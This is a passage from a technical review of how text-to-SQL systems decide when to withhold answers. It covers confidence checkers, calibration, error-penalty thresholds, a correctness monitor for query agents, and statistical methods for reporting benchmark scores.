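A third option is to have a checker examine the finished query. The checker can be a general language model that gives a verdict, or a smaller model trained on queries labelled right or wrong. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes two more elaborate checks. One translates the query back into a question, without access to the original question, and rates how well the two match on a scale of 1 to 5. The other has a language model invent a small database and the answer it expects, then runs the query on that database and compares the result with the expected answer. Together, the paper's checks flagged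 64% of the errors made by a strong text-to-SQL system.

The table shows how well several scores separate correct from incorrect queries on BIRD, measured by AUROC. Ranges cover different models or variants of a method.

| Source of confidence | Richardson | Entezari Maleki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.67 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Token probability adapted to SQL | – | 0.78–0.83 |
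| Agreement among query results | 0.61 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Confidence stated by the SQL writer | – | 0.56–0.63 |
| One language model's verdict | 0.72–0.78 | – |
| Verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.82 | – |
| Trained checker, familiar databases | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| Trained checker, new databases | 0.66–0.67 | – |

The two studies reached different results on token probabilities. Richardson found them no better than agreement in the text of the queries (0.68), while Entezari Maleki and colleagues found them clearly better than any form of agreement they tried on BIRD. The models, prompts and selection of questions differed, so a developer should compare the available scores on their own tuning questions. Trained checkers need particular care because the ones Richardson tested did well on databases used in their training but were no better than agreement on new ones.

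### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the probability that a query is correct, so about 80% of the queries that score 0.8 should be correct. A score can rank queries perfectly without being calibrated. If every correct query scored 0.6 and every incorrect one 0.5, the ranking would be perfect, but calibrated scores would be 1 and 0.

A common measure of calibration error groups queries by score and averages the gap between each group's score and its actual share of correct queries. In Richardson's study, GPT-4o's verdicts ranked queries fairly well, but the average gap was 32 percentage points. Combining GPT-4o's verdicts with Claude's and fitting the result to labelled queries reduced the gap to 3 points.

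Developers can often improve calibration without changing the score. Isotonic regression, for example, uses labelled queries to convert each raw score into an observed share of correct queries, and never gives a higher raw score a lower probability. Somov and Tutubalina found that it beat a simpler logistic curve for all five models they tested. Even after this correction, scores were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar databases and query structures.

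Recalibration made a large difference to the classifier that Song and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers. For the GPT-4o-mini agent, 44% of answers had a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were correct. After recalibration, answers with a stated probability of 70% to 80% were correct 78% of the time on new questions.

If the score is calibrated, the developer can use the break-even rule to calculate the threshold from the penalty, instead of searching for a new threshold whenever the penalty changes. At high penalties, the result depends on calibration near the top of the scale, where there may be few queries to check the calibration with.

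### The curve of error rate against coverage

Each threshold gives a coverage and an error rate among the queries returned. Plotting error rate against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. The error rate usually rises with coverage, because the system starts to return queries it is less sure of. A better confidence score gives a lower curve, with fewer errors at the same coverage.

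Richardson calculated three points on such a curve for GPT-4o-mini's BIRD queries, using a score that combined all the signals, including the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude. He set the thresholds on half of the questions, aiming for error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and measured the results on the other half. All the questions are answerable, so refusing everything scores zero and the gain can be calculated from the curve:

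gain = coverage × (1 − (1 + c) × error rate)

| Target error rate | Questions answered | Actual error rate | Gain at a penalty of 1 | Gain at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 6.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 27% | 24% | 14.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 40% | 58% | 38% | 13.9 points | −30.2 points |

At a penalty of 1, answering 27% of the questions scores about as well as answering 58%. At a penalty of 3, the strictest threshold scores best, and the most lenient scores much worse than refusing every question. Above a penalty of about 6, refusing every question scores better than using any of the three thresholds. No threshold on agreement among samples met any of the three targets.

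Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This averages the error rate over all thresholds, including many that make no sense at a given penalty. Two systems can therefore have the same area even if one is much better at the low coverage that a high penalty requires. A developer who knows the penalty should compare gains instead. If the test includes unanswerable questions, the curve also has to show wrong queries and unsupported ones separately, since an unsupported query loses one point more.

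### A designed score put to the test

Some developers set the score and its thresholds by judgement. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) examined such a score from a product made by Numberz.ai, the company they founded. The score combines checks on the tables, joins and figures in an answer with the agreement among five samples. The product shows answers that score at least 0.80, adds a warning to those that score between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds those that score below 0.60.

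When GPT-5.1 answered the questions in BIRD, the product withheld 44% of the wrong answers but also 36% of the correct ones. Most of the useful information came from agreement among the samples, but a checklist overrode it whenever an answer contained an unsupported claim, even in a side remark. Venkat and Anjali therefore changed the score to the share of the five samples whose result matched the answer shown, and allowed the other checks only to lower it. They fixed this rule, its thresholds and four predictions before generating any answers for Spider.

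Two predictions held. AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.725. The new rule withheld 8.8% of the correct answers, compared with 49.0% for the designed score, and the answers shown without a warning were no less accurate. However, it also caught fewer wrong answers, withholding 35.6% of them instead of 54.8%. The other two predictions failed. Empty results were a weaker sign of error than expected, and agreement alone ranked answers slightly better than the new rule (AUROC 0.749), although that difference may be chance.

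The preregistration was partial because Venkat and Anjali rebuilt the prompts and the answering program after setting the rule. Of the 983 answers, 73 were wrong, fewer than the 100 they had planned for. A language model supplied the labels.

Venkat and Anjali didn't apply a penalty, but their counts can be used to calculate scores with one. The next table counts every answer that doesn't meet the stated condition as a refusal. The BIRD figures come from a second run with the rebuilt program.

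| Answers returned | Spider, penalty 1 | Spider, penalty 10 | BIRD, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1% | 18.3% | −92.3% |
| Designed score of at least 0.80 | 43.6% | 16.2% | −27.2% |
| At least 3 of 5 samples match | 84.3% | 41.3% | −24.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 samples match | 82.3% | 45.7% | −7.0% |
| At least 4 of 5 match, no other check objects | 67.2% | 38.9% | 10.0% |

On Spider, returning every answer is best when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and requiring four matching samples is best when it is 10. When exactly three samples matched, 27 answers were right and 7 were wrong, so returning them is better than refusing only at penalties below 3.9. At a penalty of 10, the designed score does worse than never refusing.

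The additional checks lower the score on Spider but raise it on BIRD. Among the Spider answers with at least four matching samples, they removed 157 correct and 9 wrong answers, which raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 17. On BIRD they removed 218 correct and 46 wrong answers, which raises the score if the penalty is above 4.7. The BIRD result may be somewhat optimistic because the rule was based on an earlier run on the same questions. Still, a check that helps on one dataset may not help on another, even at the same penalty.

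### Two classifiers monitoring five agents

The system by Song and colleagues is the most complete published example of tuning refusals to a penalty. It monitors an agent that runs exploratory queries before giving a final answer to a hospital question. Two small text classifiers read the transcript as it grows. One estimates whether the question is answerable, and the other whether the agent will answer correctly.

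Each of the monitor's three interventions has its own threshold:

1. Before or during the run, it refuses if the question looks unanswerable. Song and colleagues set this threshold so that it would stop at most 0.5% of the answerable questions used for tuning.
2. In an optional mode that saves computing time, it stops a run that is unlikely to end in a correct answer. They tuned this threshold separately for each penalty.
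3. At the end, it withholds the answer if the recalibrated probability of a correct answer is below the break-even level.

Song and colleagues trained the classifiers on 6,179 questions, set the thresholds on 2,160 and tested them once on 2,101. Of the test questions, 60 (2.9%) were unanswerable, so refusing everything scores 3%, while GPT-4o with the monitor scores 24% at a penalty of 1. The table shows the gain over refusing everything in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

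| Agent with monitor | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.9 (11.3 to 30.6) | −1.0 (−5.8 to 3.4) | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.7 (8.8 to 27.0) | 4.8 (−1.7 to 13.0) | 1.5 (−1.4 to 4.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 (−1.6 to 8.1) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.1) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.5 (2.2 to 13.5) | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.3) | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.3) |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0 (0.2 to 2.1) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |

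At penalties of 4 and 9, no agent was clearly better than refusing every question. The monitor prevented the huge losses the agents had without it, but mostly by refusing nearly every question. GPT-4o had only three test answers with an estimated probability of being correct above 90%. At a penalty of 4, 79% of the answers GPT-4o returned were correct, just short of the 80% needed to break even.

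The GPT-4o-mini results show how the monitor adapts. Without it, the agent answered 84% of the questions and got 48% of those right.

| Penalty | Questions answered with monitor | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 73% |
| 4 | 17% | 86% |
| 9 | 3% | 95% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding answers at the end, partly because so few questions were unanswerable. Song and colleagues therefore reweighted the results to bring the share of unanswerable questions closer to that in EHRSQL's own validation and test sets. At a penalty of 1, GPT-4o would beat refusing everything by 16 points if 20% of the questions were unanswerable and by 12 points if 33% were. GPT-4o-mini would beat it by 15 and 12 points. With 33% unanswerable, the check for unanswerable questions would provide about half of GPT-4o's improvement over having no monitor, up from 4% in the original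 mix.

At a penalty of 1, stopping runs early saved 13% to 28% of the agents' steps and lowered the score by at most one point. Savings were larger at higher penalties, reaching 70% for one agent, but they mean little because refusing every question at the start would save all the steps.

The size of these gains depends heavily on the labels. Song and colleagues calibrated the monitor to the verdicts of their language-model judge. When they scored the same decisions by strict execution match, GPT-4o's gain at a penalty of 1 fell from 21 points to 3, and GPT-4o-mini's from 18 to 5. At a penalty of 4, GPT-4o scored 11 points lower than it would have by refusing everything, and GPT-4o-mini scored 7 points lower.

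The study also covers only one database, trains each classifier once and includes no competing confidence method. Every new agent needs its own classifiers, and the method may become less effective as agents improve. Qwen and Phi, which often failed with database errors or hastily invented answers, were the easiest to monitor. The classifiers predicted the correctness of their answers with an AUROC of 0.92 for each agent. GPT-4o's failures looked more like its successes, and the AUROC for its answers was 0.76.

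### Separate checks for wrong queries and unanswerable questions

A score that detects unanswerable questions well may be poor at detecting wrong queries. Somov and Tutubalina found that a check based on the model's uncertainty about each token caught queries for unanswerable questions more readily than wrong queries for answerable ones. Song and colleagues found a larger gap using average token uncertainty, with an AUROC of 0.947 for recognising unanswerable questions but only 0.565 for recognising correct answers from GPT-4o-mini. Both studies used EHRSQL, whose unanswerable questions are unusually easy to spot from their wording, so the gap may be smaller on other datasets.

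The reverse can also happen. In TrustSQL, GPT-4o's check of the finished query missed most of the hospital questions that needed outside knowledge.

A separate check for unanswerable questions can also act before the system does any work. In one run, a user asked for all prescriptions that a certain patient had received "in another department", a question the database can't answer. The agent went through seven steps, searching admissions, procedures and diagnoses, before it refused. The classifier had put the chance that the question was answerable below 0.1% from the start. That estimate may simply reflect the word "department", which appears almost exclusively in EHRSQL's unanswerable questions.

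Separate estimates also make it easier to adjust when the mix of questions changes. Suppose that 10% of the tuning questions are unanswerable and that, among queries with a certain score, 90% are correct, 6% wrong and 4% unsupported. If 30% of the questions in real use are unanswerable, only about 81% of the queries with that score will be correct, and at a penalty of 9 the system should refuse them. A developer who has only the combined 90% figure can't make this correction without returning to the labelled queries.

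Each extra check also causes some needless refusals. If two independent checks each withhold 10% of the correct queries, together they withhold 19%. The developer should therefore choose the two thresholds together, based on the gain of the whole system, instead of tuning each check separately.

### Limiting the rate of wrong answers

Instead of choosing a penalty, a developer can set a limit on wrong answers, such as the 10% of all questions that Liu and colleagues used in their guarantee. Refusing every question produces no wrong answers, so it meets any such limit. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the lowest threshold that met the limit, so that the system answered as many questions as it could.

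Such a limit can also be too lenient. Out of 100 answerable questions, a system might answer 40 correctly, answer 10 wrongly and refuse the rest. It meets the 10% limit, but at a penalty of 10 it scores −60%, compared with zero for refusing everything.

A limit on the error rate among the answers returned is closer to what users need. At a penalty of 10, that rate must be below about 9% for the system to score higher than one that refuses every question. But a system can meet a limit on the error rate by answering only one very easy question. A developer who sets a limit should therefore choose the threshold that returns the most correct queries within it, and report the share of answerable questions the system answers correctly.

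## How far chance moves the score, and what to report

A test contains only a sample of the questions users might ask, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. The score plus or minus two standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Penalizing errors makes the standard error larger, because the score then depends mostly on a few errors.

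### How a few errors dominate the score

The winner of the 2024 shared task on hospital records had 1,029 correct outcomes, 130 missed answers and 8 errors. With 1,167 questions and a penalty of 10, one more error in place of a missed answer would have lowered the score by 10/1,167, or 0.86 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the points divided by the number of questions. For the reliability score, the variance is

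(A + R + c²(W + U))/N − RS(c)²

For the winner at a penalty of 10, the variance per question is (1,029 + 100 × 8)/1,167 − 0.813² = 0.906. The standard error is √(0.906/1,167), or 2.8 points, compared with 0.9 points when errors carry no penalty. The eight errors are 0.7% of the outcomes but account for 88% of the variance. At the same rates of success and error, reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 9,100 questions.

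### Comparing two systems on the same questions

The winner finished 6.4 points ahead of PromptMind. The standard errors of their scores are 2.8 and 3.0 points, respectively. If the two teams had answered different questions, the standard error of the lead would be √(2.8² + 3.0²) = 4.1 points. The 95% interval would run from −1.6 to 14.4 points, so chance alone could explain the lead.

But both teams answered the same questions. A paired comparison subtracts one system's points from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. If both systems get a question wrong, the difference is zero, and the shared error adds nothing to the uncertainty about which is better. The totals don't show how many errors the two teams shared, but they allow some estimates:

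| Errors on the same questions | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 points | −1.3 to 14.2 points |
| 4 | 2.9 points | 0.7 to 12.1 points |
| 8 | 1.2 points | 4.2 to 8.7 points |

These figures assume that when only one team made an error on a question, the other handled it correctly, and that the teams otherwise differed as little as their totals allow. If the teams shared at least half of their errors, the lead is probably not due to chance.

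Ranking many systems requires more caution. Eight teams form 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would find one or two false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends both pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

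### Query precision from small counts

The simplest interval for a percentage is the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly when a system has written few queries or made few errors. The table compares it with the Wilson interval, which contains every value of the true precision whose expected range includes the observed precision.

| System in TrustSQL | Correct queries | Precision | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
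|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, flights | 43 of 46 | 93.5% | 86.3% to 100.6% | 82.5% to 97.8% |
| T5 with distance score, Spider | 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% |
| Pipeline, hospital records | 150 of 170 | 88.2% | 83.4% to 93.1% | 82.5% to 92.3% |
| T5 with threshold, hospital records | 725 of 816 | 88.8% | 86.7% to 91.0% | 86.5% to 90.8% |

In the first row, the simple interval goes above 100%. In the second, it suggests complete certainty from a single query. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For F1, which is not a plain average, they recommend a Bayesian method that draws many sets of outcome shares consistent with the counts, calculates F1 for each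 and keeps the middle 95%.

At a penalty of 10, a system needs 90.9% precision to beat refusing everything, and the flight pipeline's interval extends well below that. Its gain over refusing everything was 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so it may be no better.

When a test finds no errors, the simple interval for the error rate has zero width. The rule of three gives a better limit. After n trials with no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 3/n, n trials would produce no errors only about 5% of the time.

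The flight pipeline wrote no queries for the 476 unanswerable questions, so its true rate of unsupported queries could be as high as 3/476 (0.6%), or about three on a test of this size. At a penalty of 10, three such queries would have turned its gain of 1.4 points into a loss of 2.1.

The rule also implies that higher penalties require more evidence. At a penalty of 10, a system breaks even on answerable questions if one answer in 11 is wrong. An evaluator would need about 33 answers with no errors to be confident that the system does better than that. At a penalty of 100, the evaluator would need about 300.

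### Questions made from one template

The formulas so far treat each question as separate evidence, but many benchmarks generate questions from templates. "What is patient 100's gender?" and "Tell me patient 200's sex" need the same SQL apart from the patient number. A model that can answer one can usually answer the other, so the second question adds little information.

Lee and colleagues built the shared task's 934 answerable test questions from 134 templates. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) found similar repetition in DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark whose 450 tasks come from 113 distinct question shapes. Half of the tasks use only 12 of these shapes.

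The effect can be large when errors carry a penalty. At a penalty of 10, the standard error would remain about 2.8 points if the shared-task winner's eight errors came from eight different templates. It would be about 3.8 points if they came in pairs from four templates, and about 7.5 if all eight came from one. In that last case, the test would contain only one independent failure, and another set of templates might have had none or several.

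An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole templates, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

1. Record the template of every question. If the benchmark doesn't supply templates, group questions whose reference queries differ only in their values.
2. Draw templates at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Include all of a template's questions each time it is drawn. Draw answerable and unanswerable templates separately, so that every resample contains both kinds.
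3. Calculate the score on the resampled questions. To compare two systems, use the same resample for both and calculate the difference.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Song and colleagues used this method to compute intervals for their monitor's gains over refusing everything. At a penalty of 1, the interval for GPT-4o ran from 11.3 to 30.6 points. The test had 2,101 questions but only 41 templates. Treating all the questions as independent would have given an interval of roughly 18 to 24 points, a third as wide.

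Resampling can't produce an error that never occurred in the test. At a penalty of 9, GPT-4o's gain of 0.1 points comes from three answers that the monitor released, and the size of the gain implies that all three were correct. No resample could therefore show a loss, although a single wrong answer would have put the system below the baseline. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow on small samples. Reports should therefore give the number of errors, and the number of templates they came from, next to any interval.

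### Models that answer differently each time

Most language models generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same questions can give a different score. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 127 questions from three datasets, running each question 100 times. For each question, they recorded the share of runs that agreed with the more common verdict, correct or incorrect. This share averaged 95% on BIRD and 84% and 94% on two companies' data. On the least consistent dataset, a single run would give the less common verdict about one time in six.

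A single run can give a positive score on a question where the model loses points on average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 85% of runs and wrongly in 15%. One run will probably score 1 point, but if each wrong answer loses 10 points, the average is 0.85 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.65 points.

The remedy is to run every question several times, average its points and calculate the standard error from these averages, rather than treating five runs of 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent questions. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from impossible to easy, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half. Even unlimited runs would remove only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

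Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that on a test with 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points before the gap was statistically significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. But Wang also warns that variation between runs on fixed questions leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

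Two shortcuts for reducing noise change what the test measures. Taking the majority answer from several runs evaluates a voting system, which is right only if users will get a voting system. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, also changes its behaviour, and Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. Anavi and colleagues point to evidence that answers can vary with server load even at a temperature of zero. Fixing the random seed may not be enough to guarantee identical output either. In ABISS, Sullutrone and colleagues compared 11,286 pairs of conversations with the same prompt and seed, and still measured a variation of 4.1%.

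If a system includes a trained component, such as a checker, its score can also vary from one training run to the next. *NIFT-SQL* (2026), which trains a model to find the right tables for a question, repeated the training three times with the same data. On one benchmark, the share of questions for which the model found all the necessary tables ranged from 61.9% to 67.3%, and the paper's main reported run was the best of the three. The paper computes its intervals by resampling both the training runs and groups of related questions.

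### A model report

The report below covers the two hospital systems from TrustSQL, tested on 934 answerable and 934 unanswerable questions. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Cautious pipeline | T5 with a threshold | What readers couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / M / W / U / R | 150 / 776 / 8 / 12 / 922 | 725 / 183 / 26 / 65 / 869 | How the systems compare at their own penalty, and how few errors decide the result |
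| Query precision | 88.2% (82.5 to 92.3) | 88.8% (86.5 to 90.8) | How far to trust an individual answer |
| Coverage of answerable / unanswerable questions | 16.9% / 1.3% | 80.4% / 7.0% | That the pipeline refuses five out of six answerable questions |
| RS(1) | 56.3% (54.9 to 57.7) | 80.5% (78.2 to 82.7) | That T5 is clearly better at a low penalty |
| RS(4) | 53.1% (50.6 to 55.6) | 65.8% (60.9 to 70.8) | That T5's lead shrinks as the penalty rises |
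| RS(10) | 46.7% (41.6 to 51.8) | 36.6% (25.9 to 47.3) | That the order reverses at a high penalty |
| Gain over refusing everything, penalty 10 | −3.3 points (−8.4 to 1.8) | −13.4 points (−24.1 to −2.7) | That neither system clearly justifies its use at this penalty |
| RS(10) with 10% / 30% unanswerable | 15.3% / 31.0% | 47.2% / 41.9% | That the pipeline's lead depends on the test's unusual mix of questions |
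| Labelling | Execution match with a reference query | The same | Whether chance matches or faulty references could have changed the counts |
| Refusal procedure | GPT-4o's verdicts, with no adjustable threshold | Threshold where correct minus incorrect queries peaked, used at every penalty | Whether a different threshold might improve the score |

The intervals for precision use the Wilson method, and the others use standard errors calculated separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. All of them treat the questions as independent, but many of the hospital questions are paraphrases that share a SQL structure, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They also don't account for labelling errors, which more questions or runs would not remove.

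At a penalty of 10, the pipeline leads by 10.1 points, but an unpaired comparison gives an interval of −1.8 to 21.9. Because the interval includes zero, reporting the lead without it would make the result look more certain than it is. A paired comparison might show whether the pipeline is ahead, but it requires each system's outcome on every question.

Evaluators should publish a file with one row per question and run, containing the template, the outcome, the confidence score and the query the system wrote or withheld. Other people could then compare the system with a new one question by question, resample the templates, correct a faulty label or test a different threshold without rerunning the system.
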